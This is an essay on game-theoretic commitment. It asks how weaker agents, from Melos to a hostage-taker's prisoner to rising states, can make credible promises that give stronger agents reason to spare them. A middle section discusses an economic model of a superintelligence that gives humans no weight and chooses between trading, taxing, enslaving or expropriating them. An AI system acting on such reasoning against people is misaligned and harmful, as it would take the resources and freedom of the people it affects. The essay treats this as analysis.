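# Committing in advance to benevolence: how weaker agents can give stronger ones a reason to be kind

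## Why a stronger agent needs a reason to be kind

Benevolence here means treating another agent (a person, a state or anything else that makes choices) well even when that means giving something up, whatever the motive. An agent commits to benevolence by taking a step now that fixes how it will treat others later, or that makes it lose something if it changes its mind. The idea of commitment comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and it matters most where power is unequal. Two agents of similar strength can usually keep each other in check, because each can hurt the other. A much weaker agent, such as a small state facing an empire or an animal facing a farmer, can't do this, so if the stronger agent treats it well, it does so for some reason other than fear of retaliation. The question is whether the weaker agent can do anything in advance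 to make such treatment worthwhile for the stronger one.

### Melos, and Hume's powerless creatures

Thucydides describes a famous early version of the problem in *The History of the Peloponnesian War*. In 416 BC, during the long war between Athens and Sparta, the Athenians landed on Melos, an island that Spartans had settled, and sent envoys to demand its submission. By Thucydides' count, they had 38 ships and about 3,100 heavy infantry. In his account of the talks, written as a dialogue, the envoys see no need to claim that they are in the right. They say that questions of right arise only between equals in power, "while the strong do what they can and the weak ..."

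The Athenians refused to discuss justice, so the Melians appealed to Athens's own interest. They said that letting anyone in danger appeal to fairness protects everybody, and that Athens needed this protection as much as anyone because its enemies would take the heaviest vengeance if it fell. The Athenians replied that they did not fear the end of their empire, since a rival imperial power like Sparta is not so terrible to those it defeats. Their more fundamental reply was that by a law of nature people rule wherever they can, and anyone with Athens's power would do the same. If that is true, Athens gains nothing by sparing Melos, because a later conqueror will do as it likes whatever Athens did before.

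Thucydides records that when Melos surrendered after a siege, the Athenians killed the grown men they captured and sold the women and children as slaves. Eleven years later Athens lost its fleet, and its people spent the night fearing they would be treated as they had treated the Melians. Livius' *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens* reproduces an account in which the Corinthians and Thebans called for the city's destruction, but the Spartans refused to enslave a city that had done such great things for Greece at its time of greatest danger. The Athenians had come to fear retribution, as the Melians warned they would, but they had been right to expect restraint from Sparta. Because the Spartans cited Athens's past services rather than a general rule about mercy, the episode is poor evidence that the strong are later punished for cruelty to the weak.

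Hume comes close to the Athenian view, with a different argument, in *Of Justice*, the third section of the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. He argues that the rules of justice exist because they are useful, and that they lapse when they stop being useful. People with unlimited plenty would never have invented property, and people who loved their neighbours as themselves would not need promises. After a shipwreck, nobody blames the survivors for seizing whatever will keep them alive. Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures living among us, but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He concludes that the "laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. They could own nothing that we wanted, because we would never suffer any inconvenience from taking it.

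That leaves compassion as the only check on the stronger party, and Hume's own examples suggest that it is unreliable. Animals are his clearest example of creatures protected only by compassion. Hume writes that the Europeans' great superiority over the American Indians tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same relation to them as humans do to animals, and they abandoned humanity along with justice. Women fare better in his account. In many nations men hold women in something like slavery and have the bodily force to keep doing so, yet women commonly manage to break the men's alliance and share in the privileges of society. Someone weaker in force may still have something that the stronger party wants and cannot take by force.

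### Taking and sparing

The difficulty appears in a simple game where the stronger agent chooses whether to take what the weaker agent has, and the weaker agent has no move.

| The stronger agent's choice | Stronger agent gets | Weaker agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Take | 3 | 0 |
| Spare | 2 | 2 |

The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each agent, counting everything that agent cares about. A stronger agent with enough of Hume's compassion would value sparing the weaker agent at more than 3, and there would be no problem to solve. The game describes the case where the stronger agent's compassion is not enough. Sparing the weaker agent then leaves the stronger one 1 unit worse off, a loss called the *cost of restraint*. Protecting the weaker agent therefore requires something worth at least 1 unit to the stronger one, which is indifferent at exactly 1.

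Both agents could gain from a deal, because together they have 4 units if the stronger agent spares the weaker one and only 3 if it takes. Suppose the weaker agent offers to give the stronger one 1.5 units of its later earnings in return for being spared. If both kept to the deal, the stronger agent would end with 3.5 units and the weaker with 0.5, instead of 3 and 0.

The offer still fails, because the promise doesn't change either agent's payoffs. We can see this by reasoning backwards from the end of the game. Once the stronger agent has held back, the weaker agent keeps 2 if it breaks its promise and 0.5 if it honours it, so it breaks it. The stronger agent foresees this and expects 2 from sparing and 3 from taking, so it takes.

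Game theorists call a promise or a threat *credible* when the other side has reason to expect that its maker will carry it out. The stronger agent need not be certain. If it thinks the chance that the weaker agent will keep its promise is q, it expects 2 + 1.5q from sparing it, which is more than 3 when q is above two thirds. Promising more lowers this threshold, but even an offer of the full 2 units needs a better than even chance of being kept, and it gives the weaker agent more to gain by cheating.

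Threats have the same problem. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguishes them from warnings. People who say they will fight if attacked, and who would want to, are giving a warning, because they are only describing their own incentives. A threat in the stricter sense announces an act that the threatener has no incentive to perform, either before the event or after it. Suppose the weaker agent could spoil what the stronger one has taken, reducing the stronger agent's payoff from 3 to 1 and the weaker agent's from 0 to −1. A stronger agent that believed the threat would prefer to spare the weaker one, because sparing gives it 2 rather than 1. But after the taking, spoiling would lower the weaker agent's payoff by 1 and recover nothing.

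This version of the game has two Nash equilibria, sets of strategies in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. In one, the stronger agent takes and the weaker does not spoil. In the other, the weaker agent plans to spoil if the stronger takes, so the stronger spares. The second is an equilibrium only because the weaker agent never has to carry out its threat. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 prize in economics, Mäler explained that Reinhard Selten had found a way to exclude equilibria that rest on such empty threats and promises. According to Econlib, Selten introduced this stricter standard, subgame perfection, in 1965. In a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, no player gains by departing from its strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. By that standard the stronger agent takes, whether the weaker one promises payment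 or threatens to spoil.

### What a commitment changes

A *commitment* is a step taken now that fixes one's own later choice or changes its payoff. Schelling describes the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice", and gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. A seller who sees the bet can accept $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by having made higher prices not worth paying.

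A promise needs something to make it binding whenever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. This right helps the corporation borrow, since few would lend to a borrower they couldn't take to court. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to release a prisoner, if only the prisoner could give a binding promise not to inform. Both may search for a way to make the promise binding and find none. The kidnapper, who is the stronger party, is willing to be lenient, but the prisoner's inability to commit prevents it.

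*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how people and machines might learn to cooperate, distinguishes soft commitment devices from hard ones. In the running example, a penalty of more than 1.5 for non-payment would be a soft device, because the weaker agent could still cheat but would be worse off for it. Deducting the payment automatically would be a hard device, because the weaker agent could not cheat. Either would make the promise credible, and a stronger agent that knew of it would spare the weaker one.

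The commitment must also be *conditional*, meaning that what the agent binds itself to do depends on what the other side does. Unconditional generosity gives others no reason to treat the agent well. If the weaker agent bound itself to pay 1.5 whatever happened, the stronger agent would get 4.5 by taking and 3.5 by sparing, so it would still gain 1 more by taking.

Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. One player can solve the dilemma by committing to cooperate if and only if the other does, but not by committing to cooperate unconditionally. The researchers add that conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct, probably because they bind an agent to a more complex pattern of behaviour. The weaker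 agent in the running game is in a worse position than either prisoner because it doesn't already have cooperation to withhold and must first find something.

A weaker agent can also combine a promise with a threat. If spoiling would bring the stronger agent down only from 3 to 2.5, the stronger agent would still do half a unit better without restraint, even when the threat is credible. A credible promise of slightly more than half a unit would then make restraint the better choice. Schelling analyses a game of this type, in which a threat alone does not change the other player's choice and the commitment must also include a promise.

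### The hitchhiker

An agent that cannot rely on courts, penalties or automatic payments might still hope that others will see that its promises are sincere. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, shows how this hope can fail. A motorist's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and the only other driver there is a stranger. The motorist offers the stranger a large reward, payable on arrival, for a lift home. But the motorist cannot lie convincingly and is "never self-denying", meaning they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. Paying would be worse for them once they were home, so they know that they would not pay. The stranger can tell, and the motorist spends the night in the desert.

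Parfit argues that the motorist cannot simply decide on the spot to keep the promise, because people cannot decide to do what they know they will not do. Anyone who can make that decision has already stopped being never self-denying. The motorist would have been better off as a trustworthy person, disposed to keep promises even at a loss. People therefore have a self-interested reason to acquire this disposition if they can, even though acting on it will later be irrational by the standard of self-interest.

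*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives figures for the case. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver will take them to the city only if they agree to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. If the driver is equally likely to misjudge honest and dishonest travellers, a traveller who would pay has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000, an expected loss of $10,990. One who promises but would not pay has a 99% chance of being left to die, an expected loss of $990,000.

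The driver does not have to be that good at catching lies. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses a driver who catches them only 70% of the time. At the same stakes, the expected loss is $300,700 for a traveller who would pay and $700,000 for one who would not. Honesty remains the better policy until the driver's accuracy falls almost to 50%. How well anyone can read another agent's intentions in practice is a separate and difficult problem.

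Theories of rational choice disagree about this case. *Causal decision theory* holds that an agent should judge an act by what it brings about. Once the traveller is in the city, paying cannot cause the rescue, which has already happened, so a causal reasoner keeps the money. In the desert, the same reasoner knows this and cannot honestly promise to pay. Arbital's *Logical decision theories* describes a family of theories on which agents decide as though they determine the output of their own decision procedure. That output also determines what a good predictor will expect. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose functional decision theory belongs to this family, compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which show the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. A traveller who reasons this way treats "I pay" and "the driver foresaw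 that I would pay" as either both true or both false, and so pays.

Causal theorists reply that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition in advance even though the act it later produces is irrational, and that people who act irrationally are not made rational by a situation that enriches them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives this reply for Newcomb's problem, a related puzzle about a reliable predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if binding oneself to pay is rational, then so is predictably behaving as though one had, without the trouble of doing so. But their own theory is incomplete, because it requires an agent to ask what would follow if a fixed procedure gave a different output from the one it must give, and they concede that nobody yet has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities.

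The outcome of this dispute matters little for a weaker agent that can bind itself, because both camps accept that a binding step taken in the desert would save the causal reasoner. They disagree about whether a rational agent needs such a step, which matters more when none is available.

In the running game, the driver gets 3 by driving on, 2 by giving a free lift and 3.5 by giving a lift to someone who pays. The fare makes up for what the driver loses by helping, and the driver reads people well enough to believe that the passenger will pay it. Without the fare, a purely self-interested driver would have no reason to stop, however transparently honest the passenger was.

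A stronger agent may have four reasons to be kind. First, a willing partner may produce more than a plundered one, and a fare worth 1 to the stronger agent is one example of such a gain. Second, the balance of power may shift, and today's stronger agent may one day need the mercy of those it could now rob. Third, it may fear someone stronger still, who will treat it as it treated those below it, a thought close to Seneca's rule about inferiors and superiors. Fourth, its choice may be linked to the choices of agents that reason as it does, or that predict it as the driver predicts the traveller. Only the last two reasons could protect Hume's creatures, who have nothing to trade and no prospect of growing strong, because the first two depend on what the weaker agent can offer or become.

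## How a weaker agent can bind itself to cooperate

A weaker agent with something to trade still has to convince the stronger one that it will deliver. Schelling saw the ability to do this as a kind of bargaining power that has little to do with ordinary strength. He imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When two people there haggle over a house, the first to name a price and add those words wins, because the other can only accept the price or walk away. If the words bind only the members of one cult, those members have an advantage over everyone else. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled having the idea in graduate school and then repeatedly seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

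Most of Schelling's examples concern people who bind themselves to get a better price. A weaker agent needs to be able to bind itself so that its promise to cooperate is believable.

### Removing the chance to cheat

An agent can make a promise believable by giving up the means of breaking it. Schelling mentions that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless for that purpose. Rival firms that agree to stay out of each other's markets may likewise redesign their products so they don't suit customers there. In the running game, a weaker agent that promises 1.5 units of its harvest could choose to grow only a crop that needs the stronger agent's mill. It would then have to bring the harvest to the mill, where the stronger agent could keep its share. But the weaker agent would have to trust the stronger one not to keep the rest, so this arrangement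 protects the stronger agent better.

Schelling points out that some commitments that seem firm can be undone. The house buyer's bet, for example, is binding only while the third party insists on it, and the seller can offer that person a small sum to cancel it. A promise of payment is harder to undo this way, because only the stronger agent could release the weaker one, and the stronger agent wants the money.

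Dividing a bargain into small steps reduces what each side risks. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first may be cheated. If they take turns giving small amounts, each can stop as soon as the other does, and neither risks more than one contribution. A weaker agent could hand over its 1.5 units in fifteen instalments, each in exchange for a short period of peace. But it gains nothing by handing over the last one. A stronger agent that foresees this will take what it can just before the last instalment is due, which removes the weaker agent's reason to hand over the one before it, and so on back to the first. Instalments therefore work best when neither side knows which one will be the last.

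### Why generosity needs a condition

A prisoner's dilemma with numerical payoffs shows why a commitment to cooperate needs a condition. Each cell of the table lists the first player's payoff, then the second player's.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the first player commits to cooperate whatever happens, the second player gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so it defects. The first player then gets 0, less than the 1 it would have had without the commitment. If the first player instead commits to cooperate if the second player does and defect otherwise, the second player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates.

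Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that unconditional commitments do help in some other games, because an agent that rules out a threatening move may encourage others to cooperate.

Conditional commitments can become circular when each agent's commitment depends on the other's. One solution is to write them as programs that can read each other. Zhu and colleagues use a simpler procedure. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others have proposed, and then accepts or rejects the whole plan. If everyone accepts, the agents must carry out their proposals. Otherwise, they all choose freely. The researchers prove that this procedure makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma that both players prefer to the alternatives. Software agents that learned by trial and error under these rules also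 earned more in several social dilemmas than agents trained by other methods.

This procedure assumes enforcement, because the environment makes the agents do what they agreed to. It also gives every agent a veto, which is worth much more to a strong agent than to a weak one. A refusal would hurt both prisoners, because it would return them to mutual defection. In the running game, the stronger agent goes back to taking after a refusal and gets 3, so it will reject any plan that gives it less.

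### Paying for good treatment

Suppose the weaker agent offers a payment t in return for being spared. The stronger agent then gets 2 + t, and the weaker agent keeps 2 − t. Any payment between 1 and 2 leaves both better off, because the stronger agent gets more than the 3 it could otherwise take and the weaker agent keeps more than nothing. But once the stronger agent has held back, the weaker one would rather keep the money.

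Raub's *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009) analyses how a hostage can solve this problem. A hostage here is anything of value that a party puts up and loses if it breaks its promise. The weaker agent first decides whether to post one. The stronger agent sees this choice and decides whether to spare the weaker agent, which then pays or cheats. If it cheats, it keeps all 2 units but loses a hostage it values at K, so it ends with 2 − K instead of 2 − t. It therefore pays whenever K is greater than t.

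If the payment is 1.5, a hostage worth 2 to the weaker agent is enough to make it pay, because it gets 0.5 by paying and 0 by cheating. The stronger agent can foresee this, so it spares the weaker one and gets 3.5 instead of 3. The weaker agent can foresee that too, so it posts the hostage, since it would otherwise end with nothing. Neither agent gains by departing from this plan at any stage, so the plan is subgame perfect, unlike the bare promise. When the plan works, the weaker agent loses nothing by posting the hostage, because it keeps its promise and gets the hostage back.

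Schelling's kidnapper and prisoner could use this kind of device. If the prisoner has done something that would expose them to blackmail, they can confess it to the kidnapper. If they haven't, they might commit such an act in the kidnapper's presence. The kidnapper could then safely let the prisoner go, because he could ruin them if they talked.

Raub gives a more ordinary case. An employer would like to pay for an employee's training, but the training will make the employee attractive to other employers. The employee can buy a house near the job as a hostage, so that leaving would mean the expense and upheaval of another move. Buying the house can also be evidence of the employee's intentions. Someone who expects an offer from a distant firm has more to lose by settling down, because it would weaken their bargaining position with that firm. An employee who buys the house is therefore less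 likely to be expecting such an offer.

### What makes a good hostage

Hostages can fail because the holder misjudges how much the giver values them. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman describes an agreement between King Stephen of England and John Marshal, who handed over his second son, William, as a guarantee. Stephen took his army elsewhere, and John used the time to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen came back and threatened to kill William, John replied that he still had William's brother and could father more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill the boy, who eventually returned to his family.

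Friedman attributes the failure to Stephen overestimating how much John valued the hostage. But Stephen's reluctance to carry out the penalty was also a problem, because a hostage protects a promise only if the holder would impose it. Raub avoids this problem by assuming that anyone who cheats automatically loses the hostage. The employee's house comes close to meeting this condition, since it becomes less useful when the employee leaves the job, even if the employer does nothing.

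Handing over a hostage also gives the stronger agent one more thing to steal. If it keeps the bargain, it gets 3.5. If it takes everything, including the hostage, it gets 3 plus whatever the hostage is worth to it. It would therefore gain by breaking the bargain if the hostage were worth more than 0.5 to it. In this example, the hostage should be worth more than 1.5 to the weaker agent and less than 0.5 to the stronger one, as a family portrait might be. The employee's house fits too. Raub points out that the employer cannot expropriate it, because it has no value to the employer.

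Raub also shows that a hostage can be too valuable when the giver might lose it by accident. If the harvest fails, which happens with probability p, the weaker agent can't pay and loses the hostage. The deal is then worth 0.5(1 − p) − pK to it on average, where K is the value it places on the hostage. If the chance of failure is 10%, the weaker agent gains from the deal as long as K is less than 4.5. If the chance is 25% or higher, no hostage works, because the weaker agent gains only if K is less than 1.5, which is too little to give it a reason to pay.

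Accidents also give the stronger agent a reason to want a hostage it can use, because the hostage compensates it when the payment does not arrive. Raub reports that in laboratory experiments, such compensation has a strong effect on trust and cooperation. This conflicts with the advice to offer something the holder does not value, because the hostage that most reassures the stronger agent may also be the one it most wants to keep.

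### What force cannot take

A payment gives the stronger agent a reason for restraint only if that agent could not get the same thing by force. In the running game, taking is wasteful. The stronger agent has 2 units if it leaves the weaker one alone, and gains only 1 more by seizing the weaker agent's 2. If it could seize them without waste, it would end with 4, and the weaker agent would have to promise everything it had to match that. The weaker agent should therefore offer something that force would ruin or could not obtain, such as willing work, knowledge it can keep to itself, or goods it has not yet made.

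The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that even a pure predator can have a reason to leave people productive. A bandit passing through takes everything, but one who stays and has no rivals, often called a *stationary bandit*, does better by taking a regular share and leaving people enough that they keep working.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this reasoning to an artificial superintelligence, a computer system far more capable than the best humans. Thompson assumes that it gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own, so that it can make paperclips. It can trade for the zinc, steal all of it, or take a moderate share each year, which Thompson calls taxing. Let S be its payoff in the year it steals everything, s its payoff in each later year, when people produce less, and T its yearly payoff from taxing. Let δ, a number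 between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. It taxes rather than steals when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is what stealing costs it later, and the right side is what stealing gains it now.

Suppose the running game is repeated every year, and the weaker agent stops producing once the stronger one takes everything. Taking everything then brings the stronger agent 3 units this year but only its own 2 units in each later year. If it instead taxes the weaker agent by seizing 1 unit a year, half of which it wastes, it gets 2.5 units every year and the weaker agent keeps 1. The stronger agent prefers taxing if δ is at least one half. It would do better still if the weaker agent paid the 1 unit willingly, because without the waste it would get 3 units every year.

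Thompson applies similar reasoning to a world with several superintelligences. If people can flee to a rival that takes less, the local one has a reason to take little enough that they stay. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome for humans requires that they cannot impose credible sanctions, that they cannot leave, and that the superintelligence is short-sighted. Thompson expects it to be patient, because a digital agent with backups has no natural lifespan. But even a long-lived agent may have little reason to wait if it expects a rival to seize its territory.

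Thompson considers that possibility too, in a model where the superintelligence can take things only once. People then produce only what they need to live on, because the superintelligence would steal any surplus. If it is patient enough to wait for delivery, it pays them in advance to produce more. They need no special commitment to hold back, since anything extra they produced without payment would be stolen. Thompson says people are worse off here than under a superintelligence that taxes them. The payoffs suggest the opposite, because people paid in advance get the highest payoff in the model, while those who are taxed make a loss.

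All this depends on people being able to refuse to work. Thompson accepts that a patient superintelligence might enslave them, and argues that it would then give them food, healthcare and education as far as this raised their output. This protection is limited because it excludes anyone who cannot produce enough to justify the care.

The argument faces a bigger problem when the stronger agent has no use for the weaker one's work. Suppose machines can work the weaker agent's land equally well, so that seizing it brings the stronger agent 3 this year and 3 in every later year. Then s equals S, and the left side of Thompson's inequality is zero. The right side is still 0.5, so the stronger agent takes the land however patient it is. Patience even makes the seizure more attractive, because the extra income lasts. The stronger agent also wouldn't mind if people fled, although flight might still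 save them if they had somewhere safe to go. Sanctions would still deter it, but a weaker agent, by definition, cannot impose them.

Thompson's first reply is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at every task gains by leaving some of them to others. A superintelligence might mine zinc better than humans do, but its computing power would have more valuable uses, so it has a reason to trade with people rather than do their work itself. However, comparative advantage gives it no reason to keep people around if it can build machines for routine work with few resources and put people's land and energy to better use.

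The second reply is that a self-sufficient superintelligence would have little reason to steal, and that most of its harm would be side effects, such as pollution, which people could bribe it to reduce. But a bribe must offer something the recipient wants, and a fully self-sufficient agent may want nothing that people have. Thompson's conditions therefore make the worst outcome look rarer than it is. People who can neither impose sanctions nor leave may lose everything to a patient agent whose future income does not depend on them, as well as to a short-sighted one.

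### Promises compared with threats

An agent gives up less by making a successful threat than a successful promise, because it never has to carry out the threat. Suppose the weaker agent could bind itself to spoil whatever the stronger one takes, leaving the stronger agent with 1 and itself with −1. If the threat works, the weaker agent keeps its full 2 units, compared with 0.5 under a bargain that secures its safety. If the threat fails, it ends with −1. The threat therefore has a higher expected payoff than the bargain if it works more than half the time. Schelling adds that a threat need not hurt its target more than the threatener. The driver of a new car can threaten to crash into an old one, and the other driver may still give way.

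But the stronger agent has a reason to stop the weaker one from making such a threat, because a successful threat would reduce its payoff from 3 to 2, while a paid bargain would raise it to 3.5. Schelling observes that the best defence against a threat is to carry out the act before the other side can make the threat. A weaker agent visibly preparing to threaten may therefore bring on the attack it fears. If it is instead looking for a way to make its promise binding, it can expect the stronger agent's help, as when the kidnapper and the prisoner search for a solution together.

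Promises and threats also differ when it is time to carry them out. If a threat has failed, both sides would be better off without the punishment, so both want a way out of it. Any loophole the threatened side can see in advance weakens the threat. With a promise, a stronger agent that has kept its side of the bargain wants the promise fulfilled and will not help the weaker agent escape it.

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) draws a similar contrast in business. Credible commitments support alliances and exchange, while credible threats appear in conflict and rivalry. Both usually involve specialised investments that are hard to reverse. Williamson considers commitments arguably the more fundamental subject. In the running game, the two agents still have 4 units between them if a threat works, but 0 if it fails.

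### When both sides can make offers

Binding promises of payment can turn a loss into a gain for both sides, but agents who can make them freely do not always reach the best available result. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) study games in which players can make binding promises, before play begins, to pay one another if particular actions are chosen. They show that even when everyone knows everything about the game and contracts cost nothing, the outcome is not always efficient, meaning that some other outcome would have left the players better off overall.

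Players choose their offers for their own advantage, and they can use a binding offer to demand more as well as to give more. In the running game, for example, the stronger agent might bind itself to take everything unless it receives at least 1.9 units, while the weaker agent binds itself to pay no more than 1.1. Many payments would suit both, but none satisfies both commitments. The stronger agent therefore takes everything, and the two have 3 units between them instead of 4. Schelling had already described this sort of stalemate for bargainers whose letters cross in the post.

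*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that in two-player games, a certain type of efficiency is more common when the players take turns making binding offers than when they make them simultaneously. But taking turns does not guarantee a fair division. In the running game, a stronger agent that commits first to a price of 1.9 leaves the weaker one to choose between 0.1 and nothing. The weaker agent's ability to bind itself makes a deal possible, but how much it keeps depends partly on whether the stronger agent can bind itself too.

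### Whether agents learn to bind themselves

People may fail to use a helpful commitment because giving up freedom or information looks like a mistake. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested this with 254 participants at the University of Copenhagen. Two players, A and B, each demanded a share of 100 points. They received their demands if the total was no more than 100, and nothing otherwise. A went first. If B could see A's demand, A could ask for 99, and B's best response was to demand the remaining point. But B could commit not to look. If A knew this, A could no longer count on B to settle for what was left, and an equal split became the natural result.

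At first, fewer than 40% of the B players chose not to look. The proportion rose to more than 85% by the end of 15 rounds and averaged 70.7%. In another version, A did not learn whether B had chosen to look, so the commitment could not influence A, and only 18.2% of the B players avoided the information. People therefore distinguished between visible and hidden commitments, but many needed practice before they used visible ones. A weaker agent that meets a stronger one only once, with its survival at stake, gets no such practice. The experiment also involved people holding out for a larger share, so it is weaker evidence about whether people will bind themselves to pay someone else.

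In evolutionary models, a population of agents follows different fixed strategies instead of reasoning, and the strategies that earn more become more common. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) builds on earlier models in which an agent can propose an agreement before playing. The proposer pays a cost, ε, to set it up, and a partner who accepts and then breaks the agreement must pay compensation, δ (a different quantity from Thompson's δ). Some agents accept and keep their word, some refuse, and some accept intending to cheat.

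The prisoner's dilemma table shows what such an agreement needs. A player who agrees to cooperate gets 2 by keeping the agreement and 3 − δ by defecting against a cooperator, where δ is the compensation, so δ must be greater than 1. A proposer who always pays the set-up cost, ε, gets 2 − ε with an honest partner and 1 from mutual defection, so ε must be less than 1. According to Ogbo and colleagues, earlier theoretical and experimental work similarly concluded that commitments support cooperation when enforcement is strong enough and their benefits justify the cost of arranging them. They also describe an experiment by Chen and Komorita in which people cooperated more after pledging contributions to a common fund, and the results depended on how binding the pledges were.

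Ogbo and colleagues add unequal rewards in their own model. Two firms choose between a more profitable technology and a less profitable one, and both lose if they choose the same one. Neither wants the worse role, so the agreement includes a payment to whoever takes it. Suppose the better role is worth 5, the worse role is worth 3, and the proposer pays 0.4 to arrange the agreement. If the proposer takes the better role and pays its partner 0.8, both end with 3.8. The researchers find that the value of commitment depends heavily on how such agreements divide unequal benefits and on how severe the competition is.

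An equal division makes sense between firms that can each spoil the other's profits, but a much stronger agent doesn't need to offer one. The models also assume that whoever breaks an agreement pays compensation. A stronger agent can usually collect from a weaker one that cheats, but if the stronger agent accepts the payment and then takes everything anyway, the weaker agent can collect only if a court or some other outside power can enforce the debt.

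## Promises made before the balance of power shifts

A weaker agent that expects to grow strong has something new to offer, because it will later be able to spare or harm the agent that is stronger now. Suppose the two agents in the running game will swap places next year. If the stronger one takes everything now, it gets 3 units this year and its own 2 next year, when the weaker agent has stopped producing. If it spares the weaker agent, it gets 2 this year and nothing next year, because the other agent will then take everything. It therefore loses 3 units over the two years by showing restraint, compared with 1 if only this year counted.

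A promise to return the favour would not be enough, even if the stronger agent were sure it would be kept. Mutual restraint would give the stronger agent 2 units in each year, which is 1 less in total than it gets by taking. The weaker agent would also have to promise a payment of at least 1 unit. If it paid 1 unit, it would still end with 2 units this year and 1 next year, instead of nothing. But by the time the payment is due, it will be the stronger agent and will prefer not to pay. Its future strength may therefore lead to an attack instead of good treatment. Political scientists have studied this problem as a cause of war.

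### The bargaining model of war

War destroys things that both sides want, so both could gain by agreeing on a division beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree. He imagines two states dividing $100. Each can instead go to war at a cost of $20, with a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

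In general, let p be the probability that state A defeats state B, and let a and b be the damage war does to A and B, as shares of the prize. War is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both prefer peace if A's share is between p − a and p + b. This *bargaining range* is as wide as the total damage, and it exists even when the sides are very unequal. If A would win nine times in ten and war does each side damage worth a tenth of the prize, A will accept any share above 0.8. B's ability to do a little damage to a conqueror can therefore protect up to a fifth of the prize.

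The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide the prize. Some prizes, such as a throne, seem indivisible, but states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that two states could also settle an indivisible dispute by a lottery with the same odds as the war. Both would prefer this to fighting, because the lottery destroys nothing, but they can't rely on it because the loser could still go to war.

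A bargain can also fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If both states in the $100 example are certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division satisfies them both. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information would not disagree like this, so at least one side must know something the other does not. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Japan's leaders understood the strength of their reformed army much better than Russia's leaders did. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing Japan's plan for winning would have made it less likely to work.

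Powell thinks missing information explains too little about why wars happen. Britain went to war in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to grant his demands. Fighters in a civil war usually understand each other's strength and determination after a few years, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Some wars happen even though both sides can see a bargain they would prefer to fighting, because one of them can't be trusted to keep it.

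### Why a strong side attacks a rising one

A *preventive attack* is one that a state or other agent makes now because it expects its opponent to be stronger later. A two-period example shows how the motive arises. The strong side, which is stronger today, and the rising side, which is weaker today, have a prize worth 1 to divide in each period. Both value the second prize as much as the first. A war destroys 0.1 of value for each side. The strong side would win a war now with probability 0.9, but its chance falls to 0.2 in the second period. Whoever wins a war now gets both prizes.

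Attacking now is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 to the strong side. In the second period, the strong side could get only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by fighting, so the rising side can offer it 0.1 and keep the other 0.9. In the first period, the rising side can offer at most the whole prize, which is worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the strong side, so it attacks to get 1.7.

A binding promise would prevent the war. If the rising side gives up the first prize and commits to hand over at least 0.7 of the second, the strong side gets at least 1.7 and has no reason to attack. If the rising side hands over exactly 0.7, it keeps 0.3, more than the 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 it could expect from war.

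| Outcome | Strong side gets | Rising side gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Peace without commitment, on the best terms for the strong side | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Peace with a binding promise of 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

In this game, restraint without a promise leaves the strong side with 1.1 instead of 1.7, a loss of 0.6. The promise makes up this loss exactly by raising the strong side's second-period share from 0.1 to 0.7. The rising side could promise a share as high as 0.9 before it did no better than by fighting.

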